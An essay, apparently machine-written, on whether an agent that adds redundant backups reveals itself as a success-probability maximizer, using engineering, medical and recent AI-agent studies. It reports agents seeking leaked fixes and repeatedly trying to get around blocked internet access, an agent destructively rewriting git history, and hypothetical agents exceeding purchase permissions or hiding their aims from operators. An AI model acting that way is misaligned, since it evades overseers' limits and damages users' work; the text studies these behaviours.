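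Modern penalties are milder, but compliance is not always a defence. In 1932 a US appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather forecasts. Few tugs carried radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may lag in adopting a new device, so following common practice was not enough.

An engineer who worries about such a case may want to stop adding steel at a different point from the client, because the client pays for the extra steel and the engineer would take much of the blame for a collapse. An engineer who considered only their own interests would therefore keep adding steel until the client objected. Calgaro is more worried about the opposite pressure, from low fees and short deadlines that leave engineers too little time to check their work.

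Gold-plating, or building something more elaborate than its purpose requires, can also have a financial motive. Economists have argued since the 1960s that a regulated utility allowed to earn a return on its investment has a reason to build too much. The extra substations it builds might look to an outsider like an obsession with reliability.

Medicine has the best evidence on whether people who pile on precautions are maximizing success or protecting themselves. In a survey of 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits, published by David Studdert and colleagues in 2005, 93% said they practised defensive medicine. Many ordered scans or tests that they did not think the patient needed. Those doctors could have been trying to raise the chance of a correct diagnosis, however small the gain or great the expense. But 42% had also restricted their practice in the previous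 three years, for instance by giving up procedures prone to complications or avoiding patients with complicated problems. Turning away a difficult patient doesn't improve that patient's health, but it does reduce the doctor's risk of being sued.

Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found further evidence in the US military health system, where active-duty patients could not sue over care in military hospitals. They estimated in 2019 that this immunity reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. So at least some of the extra care was a response to the threat of a lawsuit. The survey relies on doctors' own reports, and a 5% saving suggests that defensive medicine is a modest part of hospital care.

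Self-protection can look like maximizing because someone else pays for it. A doctor who faces a small legal risk and pays nothing for scans will order one, and may order another. The same doctor would probably stop sooner if the practice had to pay for them.

### Who chooses the stopping point

Optimizing, satisficing and rule-following each fit part of the evidence, and people in the same system often differ in which they do. Van Dantzig and Rackwitz minimized costs, Google's engineers work to a threshold, and a designer applying a safety factor of 1.5 follows a rule. In each case there is a limit to how much caution they apply, and the person doing the work usually did not set it.

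Calgaro explains that a structural design code already contains the judgements common to most designs, and that an engineer who uses it "implicitly accepts those judgements", often without fully understanding the reasons for them. A dike engineer works to a probability set by law, and an electricity planner to a number from the 1940s. Even doctors and engineers who do more than the standard requires tend to stop when an insurer or a client refuses to pay.

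## What redundancy reveals about the agent that adds it

The reverse inference, that an agent which makes a backup nobody asked for is a success-probability maximizer, relies on three premises:

1. A success-probability maximizer adds redundancy after it seems to have reached its goal.
2. This agent added redundancy after it seemed to have reached its goal.
3. A prudent agent would not have done that.

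Soares's broom illustrates the premise that a maximizer would make backups, but that premise alone is not enough to conclude that an agent that makes a backup is a maximizer. Burglars wear gloves, but so do gardeners, so gloves don't show that someone is a burglar. The conclusion also requires that a prudent agent would not have made the backup.

Adding redundancy to something that already works does not show that an agent will never stop adding it. People usually add redundancy to something that already seems to do its job. A plant engineer buys a second pump while the first is running well, and the Dutch raise dikes that are still holding back the sea. These people all stop at some point, but an observer who saw only the second pump or the higher dike could not tell that they would stop.

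The argument also assumes that every agent is either a maximizer or prudent. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a robot that is neither. It reconsiders its route at every step and accepts any plan that is no worse than the current one. Sensor noise repeatedly makes one of several near-identical routes look a fraction of a percent better, so the robot keeps switching plans and puts off setting out. Its endless pursuit of tiny gains makes it worse at its task, which a maximizer would avoid. The suggested remedy is to replan only when the improvement exceeds a threshold and outweighs the effort of switching.

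A narrower version of the argument counts redundancy as evidence only when it goes beyond what any cost calculation, stated target or accepted standard would justify in the circumstances. It holds that a prudent agent would have stopped sooner and that this agent did not. A second copy of the archive would not count as evidence, but a fiftieth might.

Even this version has exceptions. Someone who looked only at the steel in the German motorway bridges, or at the scans ordered by doctors who feared lawsuits, might have mistaken the engineers and doctors for maximizers. Excess redundancy can therefore be evidence that an agent is a maximizer, but not proof.

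### How far one backup should change an observer's mind

All four kinds of agent would normally make a second copy of valuable records, so an observer who sees the copy learns almost nothing about which kind of agent made it. The LessWrong post *AGI is likely to be cautious* leans towards the view that nearly all goals should lead to cautious behaviour. If that is right, caution in general is poor evidence about what an agent wants.

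A fifth copy is more informative. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of agents are maximizers, that a maximizer with spare disks is almost certain to make a fifth copy, and that a prudent agent makes one 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 agents, all 10 maximizers and about 50 of the 990 prudent agents would make one. An agent that makes a fifth copy therefore has about a 10 in 60 chance, or 17%, of being a maximizer.

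This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence:

P(maximizer, given the extra copy) = q m ÷ (q m + (1 − q) s)

Here q is the share of maximizers among all agents, m is the chance that a maximizer makes the copy, and s is the chance that a prudent agent does. The result rises from 1% to 17%, but the agent is still about five times as likely to be prudent. With m equal to 1, the answer depends on the other two numbers as follows:

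| Chance that a prudent agent adds the backup | If 1% of agents are maximizers | If 10% of agents are maximizers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 10% |
| 50% | 2% | 18% |
| 5% | 17% | 69% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 99% |

Repeated observations of one agent can share a cause, just as pump failures can, so seeing the agent make a fifth copy on another occasion may add no evidence that it is a maximizer. If prudent agents overshoot purely by chance, the second observation raises the probability that the agent is a maximizer from 17% to about 80%. If the same 5% of prudent agents overshoot every time because they misjudge the value of the records, the probability stays at 17%.

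Stopping is stronger evidence about an agent than continuing. If a maximizer with free disks has a 99% chance of making the fifth copy, an agent that has free disks and doesn't make it has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a maximizer. This assumes that the agent didn't hold back to avoid alarming its operators, which a shrewd enough maximizer might do.

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) used the same rule to classify systems by their behaviour. They calculated the probability that a system is an "agent", described by the goal it pursues, rather than a "device", described by how it reacts to each input. They tested the method on a triangle moving around a simulated grid that contained four coloured balloons. One set of explanations had the triangle heading for one of the balloons. In the other set, each move depended only on the triangle's last move and what was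 in front of it. They gave the two sets equal probability at the start and updated those probabilities as the triangle moved. They also allowed for occasional wrong moves, so one detour did not rule out a goal.

An observer of an agent's backups should allow for mistakes, since a prudent agent may sometimes make a stray copy. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grids. The triangle they observed had four possible goals, but an observer of a real AI agent has no such list.

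### Where a cost-weighing agent would stop

An observer has to know where a prudent agent would have stopped before calling a fifth backup excessive. Suppose an AI agent buys pumps for a plant that needs one working pump. Each pump costs $1,000, and the plant loses $1 million if they all fail. The failure probabilities are the same as in the earlier example, where pumps share a tenth of their failures.

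| Pump | Expected loss that it prevents | Loss from a total failure at which it is worth $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Second | about $8,900 | about $112,000 |
| Third | about $80 | about $12.5 million |
| Fourth | about 72 cents | about $1.4 billion |
| Fifth | less than 1 cent | about $154 billion |

A cost-weighing agent buys the second pump and stops, because the third costs $1,000 and prevents only about $80 of expected loss.

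Suppose the plant's owner finds that the agent has bought three pumps. The agent may have no limit on how many it would buy, but there are other explanations. The third pump was worth buying if the agent thought a failure would cost more than about $12.5 million, perhaps because the plant supplies a hospital, or if it found a pump for less than $80. The agent may also have distrusted the supplier. If each pump had a 1 in 10 chance of failing, the third would prevent about $7,400 of expected loss.

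In all these cases the agent has a stopping point, but the owner has put it in the wrong place. An observer can allow for this by working out what an agent that weighs costs would have to believe to buy each extra pump. A sensible agent might believe the stakes are high enough to justify a third pump, but to justify a fifth it would have to believe that a dry plant would cost about $154 billion. A better explanation for the fifth pump is that the agent is following an unusual standard, has made a mistake or is a maximizer.

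The same calculation works for an agent that checks its work. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) considers agents that pass work along a chain and can choose how thoroughly to check it. Raising the level of checking from v − 1 to v is worthwhile if

κ<sub>v</sub> − κ<sub>v−1</sub> ≤ λ (1 − g) μ (ρ<sub>v</sub> − ρ<sub>v−1</sub>)

The left side is the extra cost of the more thorough check. On the right, λ is the loss from a wrong result, g is the chance that the agent's own step goes wrong, μ is the chance that the work it received was wrong, and ρ is the share of those inherited errors that a check removes. Suppose a wrong result costs $100, g is 10%, μ is 5%, and the more thorough check removes 95% of inherited errors while the simpler one removes 80%. The more thorough check is worth at most 67.5 cents extra. If the agent's own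 step is the main source of error, even a perfect check is worth little, just as a third pump adds little when most of the remaining failures would affect all the pumps.

But higher stakes do not always justify more checking. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) analyses an agent that has stored a fact that may be false. The agent can act on the fact, refrain at a fixed cost, or pay to check it first. In an invented example, the fact has a 10% chance of being false, refraining costs $100, and a check costs $5. The check never rejects a true fact but misses one false fact in five.

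If acting on a false fact would cost less than about $160, the agent should act without checking. Between about $160 and $4,350, it should check once. Above $4,350 it should refrain, because a fact that passes the check still has about a 2% chance of being false. A prudent agent might therefore check only when the stakes are moderate. A success-probability maximizer whose goal required it to act would never refrain, whatever the stakes, because it cannot succeed at a task it does not attempt.

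### Which changes separate the agents

An observer learns more by changing the agent's circumstances than by only counting pumps. Suppose the plant starts with no pumps and the agent has $10,000 to spend. The agent knows the prices, the failure probabilities and the cost of a failure, and any money it doesn't spend goes back to the plant. The plant's manager has said a 99.5% chance of keeping the water running is enough, and the site's standard calls for one spare pump. The table assumes that the satisficer picks the cheapest option that meets the manager's target.

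| What changes | Success-probability maximizer | Cost-weighing agent | Satisficer | Rule-follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 pumps | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Price of a pump falls to $50 | 200 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Stakes rise to $20 million | 10 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Plant already has 2 pumps | Buys 10 more | Buys none | Buys none | Buys none |
| For $400, a separate power supply halves the shared failures | Power supply and 9 pumps | Power supply and 2 pumps | 2 | 2 |
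| Manager's target rises to 99.895% | 10 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Pumps are free, with 10 in stock | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Agent lacks permission to buy more than 1 pump | Buys more anyway | Buys 1 more, unless it counts the breach as costing over about $7,900 | Buys 1 more, unless it treats the permission as a limit | 1 |

In the unchanged case, the three prudent agents behave identically and only the maximizer differs. The later rows show which changes make the prudent agents behave differently from one another.

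Both the maximizer and the cost-weighing agent buy more when the price falls, so responding to price does not show that an agent weighs costs. The money left over is better evidence. The cost-weighing agent buys three pumps at $50 each and has $9,850 left, while the maximizer spends everything. Raising the stakes also distinguishes them, because the maximizer ignores the stakes.

If the pumps are free, the cost-weighing agent takes all ten, as a maximizer would, because each one slightly reduces the expected loss. The satisficer in the table still stops at two. Tucker (2016), in *How to think about satisficing*, distinguishes two reasons for choosing less than the best. Some people aim at the best but hold back because of a competing consideration, such as cost. Others choose something good enough because it gives them what they really want. The cost-weighing agent belongs to the first group,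 so removing the cost removes its reason for holding back.

A satisficer responds mainly to its target. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) argues that satisficing is more than a low-effort approximation to optimizing, and that an organism's attitude to risk can switch depending on whether it has met its goal. So an observer should watch the agent both below and above the target, since below it a satisficer may work as hard as a maximizer.

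A satisficer sometimes has to act like a maximizer to meet its target. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) gives the example of Sally, who is satisfied with an expected nine paperclips. She is about to toss a coin on a game show. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, she can accept nine, or turn them down and get ten. If she plans to accept nine, her expected total is only 8.5, so she has to plan to hold out for ten, as a maximizer would. But when a satisficer is above its target, its rule allows any number of extra pumps, so the number it adds is hard to interpret.

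The choice to buy the power supply distinguishes agents that work out why pumps fail from those that only need enough pumps. The maximizer and the cost-weighing agent buy it because reducing failures that affect all the pumps at once does more good than adding a third pump. The rule-follower ignores it because the site's standard is based on the number of pumps, and the satisficer already has enough pumps.

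Buying a third pump without permission is stronger evidence of a maximizer than buying a second one without permission. The second pump prevents $8,900 of expected loss, so an agent that weighs costs against benefits will buy it without permission unless it gives serious weight to the breach itself. The third pump would not be worth its price even with permission. Buying the second pump without permission still shows that the agent is not following the site's rules, which may worry the owner more than an excessive number of pumps bought with permission.

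### An agent that aims for exactly 97%

Some proposed agents must hit a target exactly. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, a summary of the SatisfIA project's research, begins with agents that try to make the expected value of some variable equal a given number.

Suppose such an agent has to keep the water running with a probability of exactly 97%. One pump gives 99%, so the agent buys no spare and has to make the plant less reliable, for instance by arranging about a 2% chance of switching the pump off. None of the agents in the table would do that, so giving the plant a better pump than it needs is a good way to find an agent with an exact target. Google's engineers also deliberately take their Chubby service down, but only to make other systems safer.

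An agent with an exact target may take extreme precautions without owning any spare pumps or buckets, so an observer who counted only spares would miss them. *only optimize to 95*, a LessWrong discussion, considers a magic broomstick that has to become 95% sure that a cauldron is full. One contributor suggests that the AI might destroy everything except the cauldron, so that nothing could later shift the probability, and install a random device that destroys the cauldron slightly less than 5% of the time. A reply changes the target to "95% or more", which makes the broomstick a satisficer that no longer needs to be so precise.

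### What no observation can separate

We can't infer an agent's goal from its lack of redundancy if it had no means of adding any. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) discusses a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. Nothing the mouse does can get it cheese, so a mouse that wants cheese is indistinguishable from one that wanders at random. Similarly, an agent with no money or disks makes no backups, whatever its goal.

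Other pairs of agents remain indistinguishable whatever the observer changes. A cost-weighing agent that treats a dry plant as an infinite loss will buy every pump that a maximizer buys, at any price. The observer can tell a cost-weighing agent from a maximizer only if the agent's estimate of the loss is finite, and may need to try a wide range of prices. An agent that puts the loss at $200 billion buys five pumps at $1,000 each but only four at $2,000 each, because the fifth would prevent only about $1,300 of expected loss. A satisficer whose target is out of reach is also indistinguishable from a maximizer, because it will keep trying for as long as a maximizer would.

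Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove more generally that more than one combination of what an agent wants and how it plans can explain the same behaviour. Neither watching the agent in more environments nor preferring the simplest explanation solves this, because some wrong explanations fit all of the agent's behaviour, are about as simple as the right one, and would lead to bad decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need assumptions they cannot get from observation alone.

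In the pump buyer's case, it is useful to assume that the agent accepts the prices, stakes and probabilities in its instructions. An experimenter can make this assumption more plausible, though not certain, by asking the agent to estimate what a failure would cost.

### An experiment with pumps

An experimenter could test an AI agent by giving it control of a simulated plant and running each row of the table as a separate condition. In a similar experiment with people, Hey, Permana and Rochanahastin (2017), in *When and how to satisfice*, gave 48 participants 100 problems each. Every problem had a hidden set of payoffs between 1 and 100. Participants could take the lowest payoff for free, pay a small fee to learn whether any payoff reached a level they chose, or pay a different fee to get the highest payoff. Some faced four combinations of fees and others faced a hundred.

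Hey and colleagues tested a theory of when and how people should satisfice. Its predictions about how people satisfice were more accurate than its predictions about when they do. So even a prudent agent may not move from two pumps to three at exactly $80, the calculated price at which a third pump becomes worth buying. The experimenter should test several prices between $20 and $300, on both sides of $80, and look for a change in the right direction at roughly that price.

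The final number of pumps is not enough to judge an agent by. Caplin, Dean and Martin note in *Search and Satisficing* that final choices alone can test the satisficing model only if we assume that people always search in the same order. They had students choose among amounts of money written out as long sums, and recorded how each student's provisional choice changed. In one experiment, payment depended on what the student had selected at a random moment, so students had reason to keep the best option they had found selected at all times. Most students stopped once they found an amount above a fixed level. The optimal strategy there was to lower that level over time, but the researchers found no evidence that students did so. They could not have told a fixed level from a falling one using the final choices alone.

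The pump experiment should therefore record, in order, every purchase and check, along with the money left, any attempt to exceed a permission, and the agent's estimate of the cost of a failure. The experimenter should ask for the estimate in separate sessions so that the question does not influence the purchases.

It would also help to know whether the agent's choices are consistent enough to interpret. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) suggests giving a language model a role, a set of prices and an income, asking it to divide the income among several goods, and checking its choices for contradictions. Suppose the agent could afford either five pumps or two pumps and a new roof, and chose the five pumps. If it chooses two pumps and the roof at other prices, where the five pumps would cost less, no fixed set of preferences explains both choices. An agent that always spends everything on pumps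 passes this test perfectly, and so does one that weighs costs ideally, so the test can't distinguish between them.

Several things besides an agent's goal can change how much it checks its work. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) kept tasks and prompts fixed and varied only the reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much computation a model uses. Agents checked their work more at higher settings, without reliably getting better results. *Trust Over Fear* (2026), a small study of nine debugging scenarios, varied the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before its task. Under one prompt the agent stopped at the first obvious fix, and under another it kept investigating after finding a plausible one. The experimenter should hold the effort setting and system prompt constant while the prices and stakes change, then repeat the experiment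 with other settings and prompt wordings.

Each condition also needs many runs. Sun and colleagues ran most of their agent tasks once per setting to save money, and they acknowledge that chance explains some of the differences they saw. Each run should be a separate session, so that an agent does not buy three pumps in one condition because it bought three in the previous one.

Before running anything, the experimenter should write down which results would support each explanation:

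- **Success-probability maximizer.** The agent spends nearly all its money whenever another pump would help, buys no more when the stakes rise, and keeps buying after it passes the manager's target.
- **Cost-weighing agent.** It usually leaves most of its money unspent, and it buys a third pump when the price falls far enough or the stakes rise far enough.
- **Satisficer.** It buys a third pump when the manager's target rises, but not when the price falls or the stakes rise.
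- **Rule-follower.** It buys a third pump when the site's standard changes from one spare to two, and otherwise buys two.

One more condition would detect an agent that adds pumps out of habit or because of a fault, like the robot that keeps replanning. Here, every pump after the second overloads the plant's wiring and makes total failure more likely, as a third engine did in the invented aircraft example. A maximizer that understands this stops at two, so an agent that buys ten anyway is not maximizing its chance of success.

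The experiment may not support any of these explanations. If the number of pumps changes more with the wording of the instructions than with the prices and stakes, the agent may not have a stable rule for choosing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that the results of similar tests on language models depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject matter. An agent that realizes the plant is simulated might also treat the money as worthless, in which case it would buy all ten pumps even if it normally weighs costs.

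## How current AI agents compare with the engineering benchmark

In 2025 and 2026, researchers measured how often AI agents check their work, guard against errors in their code or overshoot a target. Hardly any studies varied the price of a precaution, the cost of a failure or the existing margin while holding everything else fixed, as the pump experiment would. Without such changes, researchers can measure how much caution an agent applies, but usually can't tell whether the agent is maximizing its probability of success or being prudent.

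### More effort, more checking

The most detailed figures come from the October 2026 paper on reasoning effort by Sun and colleagues. They tested eight language models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, tasks in a computer terminal (Terminal-Bench) and repairs to real software projects (SWE-Bench Pro). For 30 terminal tasks and 30 repairs, they had a model label what the agents did at each step, then counted how often an agent planned a check, ran one or confirmed that a result was as expected.

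On the software repairs, all eight models checked their work more at the highest setting than at the lowest. On the terminal jobs, Claude Sonnet 5's average number of checks rose from 6.6 to 12.3 on tasks it passed at both settings, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both.

The extra effort did not always solve more tasks. These are the results for 44 software repairs, comparing the lowest setting with reasoning switched on and the highest setting tested:

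| Model | Solved at lowest effort | Solved at highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24 | 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 24 | 31 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 22 | 27 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 26 | 26 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 21 | 25 |
| Inkling | 11 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 22 |
| GLM-5.2 | 24 | 19 |

Five models improved, one stayed level and two got worse. Because these were single runs, chance could explain the smaller differences. The gains may also come more from longer reasoning than from checking.

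On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Sun and colleagues call this overspending, but the comparison relies on hindsight. A spare pump is also unnecessary in any year that the first pump works, but the engineer does not know in advance which years those will be.

A fairer comparison includes the failures. Using published runs on 113 longer software tasks, Sun and colleagues calculated what would happen if an agent could try again after failing. These are the figures for GPT-5.6-sol, with the last column worked out from the other two:

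| First attempt, then retry | Tasks solved | Average cost per task | Cost of each extra task solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort, then low | 59.6% | $1.69 | |
| Low effort, then extra high | 76.8% | $3.80 | about $12 |
| Extra high effort, then extra high | 79.9% | $6.04 | about $73 |

The returns fall less steeply than they did for backup pumps. The third pump prevented about a hundredth as much loss as the second, while the price of another solved task rises about sixfold. Whether $73 is too much depends on what a solved task is worth, so an observer can't call the extra effort needless without knowing that value. A firm that would otherwise pay a programmer $200 for the task should want the most expensive policy.

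When an agent checks its own work, the same misunderstanding can affect both the work and the check, just as one power cut can stop two pumps. On a task called dna-insert, GPT-5.6-sol's highest-effort run reported that its answer met a numerical limit, but the answer failed the external test of that limit. The low-effort run passed.

Extra work can also do damage. On the sanitize-git-repo task, GLM-5.2's maximum-effort run did more checking than its lower-effort run, but rewrote the project's history and removed a saved version that the external test required it to keep. The lower-effort run passed. If the agent rewrote the history to be thorough, the case resembles Fermi 1, where the liners blocked the coolant. One run at each setting is too few to show whether higher effort makes this mistake more likely.

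Raising the effort setting is more like a manager asking for a higher standard than a change in price or stakes, and a satisficer or a rule-follower would respond by checking more. At high settings, the resources the models used on easy tasks did not fall back towards what they had needed at low settings, which is evidence against the models carefully weighing whether extra effort was worthwhile. Sun and colleagues say that effort works more like a fixed multiplier than a budget that an agent can leave partly unused.

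### Telling an agent that thinking costs money

In one part of the study, Sun and colleagues did tell the model that longer thinking costs more money and takes more time. Their note, which the model read with the description before each task, added that longer thinking often decides whether a hard task gets solved but doesn't help on easy ones. The model then had to choose the lowest setting it believed would solve the task.

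The models' choices were not consistently better than random ones. On the original software repairs, for example, Kimi K3 solved 79.5%, the same share as a random choice of settings would have, at a cost only 3.1% lower. An agent can't weigh costs well if it can't tell how likely it is to fail, and these models seem to have predicted that poorly.

The note included no amounts and never changed, so the test cannot show whether a model would choose less thinking if thinking cost ten times as much. Repeating the test at several prices, and with different losses for a failed task, would be a simple way to find out.

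An external stopping rule worked better. An agent that started at low effort and retried at the highest setting only if an external test failed solved at least as many tasks as one that always used the highest setting. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol's success rate rose from 83.0% to 88.6%, and the cost fell by 17.4%. Some of the gain comes from the second attempt that this rule allows, and many real jobs have no reliable test to trigger it. Where such a test exists, it determines when the agent can stop, much as a building code does for a designer.

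### Too many guards or too few

Programmers call code defensive when it guards against problems that may never happen, such as a missing value or an unavailable service. Examples of AI agents overdoing this are easy to find. *AppForge* (2025), which tests whether models can build whole Android apps, reproduces code in which GPT-5 went beyond the basic requirements by checking that a search box exists before using it and opening a different settings page if the first is unavailable. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) lists over-engineering trivial tasks as a type of coding agent failure.

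These guards are less clearly needless. Android phones differ by manufacturer, and GPT-5 gave this as the reason for the second settings page in a code comment. An experienced developer might have done the same.

Studies that count guards mostly find too few:

- *A Preliminary Study on the Robustness of Code Generation* (2025) compared model-written code with human-written code and found that 43.1% of it, on average, was less robust. Missing checks for absent values were a common fault.
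- In *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026), researchers gave three models the same 150 prompts about construction safety. GPT-4o mini included error handling in 3.3% of its scripts, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 21.3% and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 23.3%.
- *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) analysed 86,726 errors in code from seven models and repeatedly found weak handling of inputs and missing boundary checks.

These studies tested for missing protection, so they would not have detected unnecessary checks. The construction study is the most relevant to stakes, since mistakes on a building site can injure people. But the researchers did not compare its prompts with similar lower-stakes ones, so the low figures don't show that the models ignored the danger.

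An agent can also add too much protection in one place and too little in another. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 sets of code changes from five coding agents. About half of those that changed the program also changed its tests. Of the submissions that changed both, only 35.9% in Java and 22.5% in Python had tests that ran code the existing tests had missed. Error-handling code was the least tested, and tests missed up to 86% of it in Java and 81% in Python.

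Some of the extra tests may be useful, because they can run the same lines with new inputs. But overall, this looks like adding a third pump while leaving the shared power supply without a backup. An agent that understood the program and was maximizing its chance of success would have tested the error handling first.

### Overshooting without maximizing

The best evidence of runaway behaviour comes from very simple simulations. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini on four tasks, running each model ten times per task for 100 steps. In one task, the model had to keep a randomly drifting level near a target of 100. At each step it could add any amount, earning one point per unit added. If the level was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost ten points for every unit of the difference.

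Both models mostly succeeded in this task, where the existing margin did vary. They added nothing when the level was already high enough, just as a plant engineer who has enough pumps doesn't add another.

When the models had to control two such levels at once, they often failed. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both near their targets for seven steps and then began raising the second, by as much as 325 units at a time. The second level finished almost 11,000 units above its target. At step 99, adding 325 units earned 325 points, while the penalty for the excess was about 110,000 points.

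The model maximized neither its total score nor its points for adding, so its behavior only superficially resembles that of a paperclip maximizer. It would have stopped adding if it were maximizing the total score, and it would have entered a number far larger than 325 if it cared only about the points for adding, since the task set no upper limit.

In another task, the model divided up to ten units between two totals at each step, and a unit was worth less the larger the total it went into. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten units into the first total at every step from 11 to 100. On the last step, this earned about 0.9 points, while putting the same units into the second total would have earned about 6.3. A hint in the prompt about keeping the totals balanced reduced such failures but did not eliminate them.

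Pihlakas and Kuriakose illustrate these failures with selected runs and give no overall failure rates. Some runs went well from start to finish. Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. They suggest, among other explanations, that a model starts to copy its own recent answers instead of following the instructions. An experimenter could check this by hiding the earlier answers, which the model doesn't need for these tasks.

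Larger models can be repetitive too. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game where players chose which of six potions to attempt each turn and learned to brew them by trial and error. People chose the same potion twice in a row about 54% of the time, while GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B repeated their choices much more often and preferred the easier recipes.

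GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B scored better than people during the game but did much worse in a surprise test on all the potions. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved more like a person. Brewing a known potion again earns another success but teaches the player nothing. Since the game had no penalty for using a turn and no stakes, the repetition could reflect a preference for easy successes or a habit.

### Agents that stop too soon

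Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked whether models use all the ability they have. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result within the model's ability − random result)

If random choices would build a 15 cm tower, the model could build a 17 cm tower by using its full ability, and it actually builds a 16 cm tower, its goal-directedness is 0.5. A value of 1 means that the model did as well as it could.

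In one task, Everitt and colleagues gave a model three to five blocks and asked it to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The model could measure a block repeatedly, with a typical error of 10% of the block's height each time. For a 7.5 cm block, averaging four measurements cuts the typical error from 0.75 cm to about 0.38 cm, and averaging sixteen cuts it to about 0.19 cm. To find out what a model was capable of, they first tested it on measuring alone, then simulated the towers it would build with that accuracy.

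In one study, eight models each attempted every task 30 times, and most were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The models often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Prompts designed to motivate them helped only a little.

Measuring had no penalty apart from the extra steps it took. A success-probability maximizer would have kept measuring for as long as it could, and so would a cost-weighing agent that saw no drawback in extra steps. Most of these models stopped sooner, behaving more like satisficers with a low standard, or like agents that had lost track of why accuracy mattered. Since stopping is stronger evidence than continuing, this is the clearest sign in any of the studies that an agent was not a maximizer. However, Everitt and colleagues excluded runs of more than about 100 steps, which would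 have removed any run in which an agent never stopped measuring. They say that such long runs were rare for the larger and newer models.

The debugging study *Trust Over Fear*, published in March 2026, measured how much a system prompt can change when an agent stops. It ran Claude Sonnet 4 five times on each of its nine problems with each of three prompts.

| System prompt | Average steps over nine problems | Average faults found |
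|---|---|---|
| No added instructions | 27.6 | 69.0 |
| Trust in the agent, with a method for thorough investigation | 48.0 | 83.0 |
| Threats of replacement | 30.8 | 73.8 |

The paper overstates the change when it describes the agent with the trust-based prompt as going from satisficing to maximizing. The agent averaged about five steps per problem in a program of 26 files, all of which it could read, so it still stopped long before it ran out of things to check. Returns fell here too, from 2.5 faults per step without added instructions to about 0.7 for each of the 20 or so additional steps.

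The step counts are more dependable than the fault counts. The same person wrote the trust-based prompt, ran the study and classified the faults. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, the reported number of hidden faults the agent found (51) exceeds the total number of hidden faults (33). The prompt also told the agent to exhaust its options, so the result shows that it followed instructions, as a rule-follower would too.

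The threatening prompt came closest to raising the stakes in this study, but it raised them for the agent, not for the program's owner. The agent took only 12% more steps, a difference that chance could explain. It may not have believed the threat, or it may have had no reason to care about being replaced.

### Rewards or habits

Where agents do add needless checks, two explanations don't require a maximizer. The first is how developers train them. Developers often reward a coding agent when its program passes a set of tests. If the tests include inputs that the agent has not seen, and extra checks carry no penalty, training will favour extra checks. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) contains a prompt that follows the same logic. It includes instructions to make the code robust because "the hidden tests probe exactly those" inputs that go beyond the reported example, and not to gold-plate.

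This explanation only partly rules out an agent that maximizes its probability of success. Such an agent would score its actions by success alone, regardless of the resources used, so training with a reward that does the same could produce similar behavior, at least on similar tasks. But some developers now penalize computation during training, so their agents have at least faced a tradeoff between success and computation. Sun and colleagues report that Kimi K3's developers penalize attempts that exceed a budget and that Inkling's penalize every token, the small chunks of text that a model processes.

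The second explanation is that models copy habits from the human code they learned from. *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026) gives the example of a video post that may contain either a link code or a video file, but not both. The correct program refuses a file whenever a link code has been set, even an empty one. Qwen 2.5 Coder's program also checked that the link code was not empty. This extra check made the program less strict, because it accepted a file when the link code was set but empty. The paper suggests that the model had learned several common ways to check for unset text and could not tell which one the user wanted.

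*A Taxonomy of Inefficiencies in LLM-Generated Python Code* (2025) also found that models' code has inefficiencies similar to those in human code, which fits this explanation.

Habit seems the better explanation for defensive code, because it accounts for guards that are unnecessary in one place and missing in another. Training is more likely to explain why checking increases with the effort setting, since human code has no such setting to copy. Developers could test these explanations by comparing the same model before and after the stage of training that rewards passing tests. If the extra checks appear only afterwards, habit is not the main cause.

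### Precautions and permission

Sun and colleagues also found agents looking for the answers. The original software repair tasks left the official fix in each project's history, and GPT-5.6-sol opened it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high effort. After the researchers removed the fixes and restricted internet access, the agent still tried to find answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at extra high, although the restrictions blocked these attempts. Programmers often look up existing fixes, so an agent might reasonably assume that it may do the same, but repeatedly trying to get around a block it knew about would be harder to excuse.

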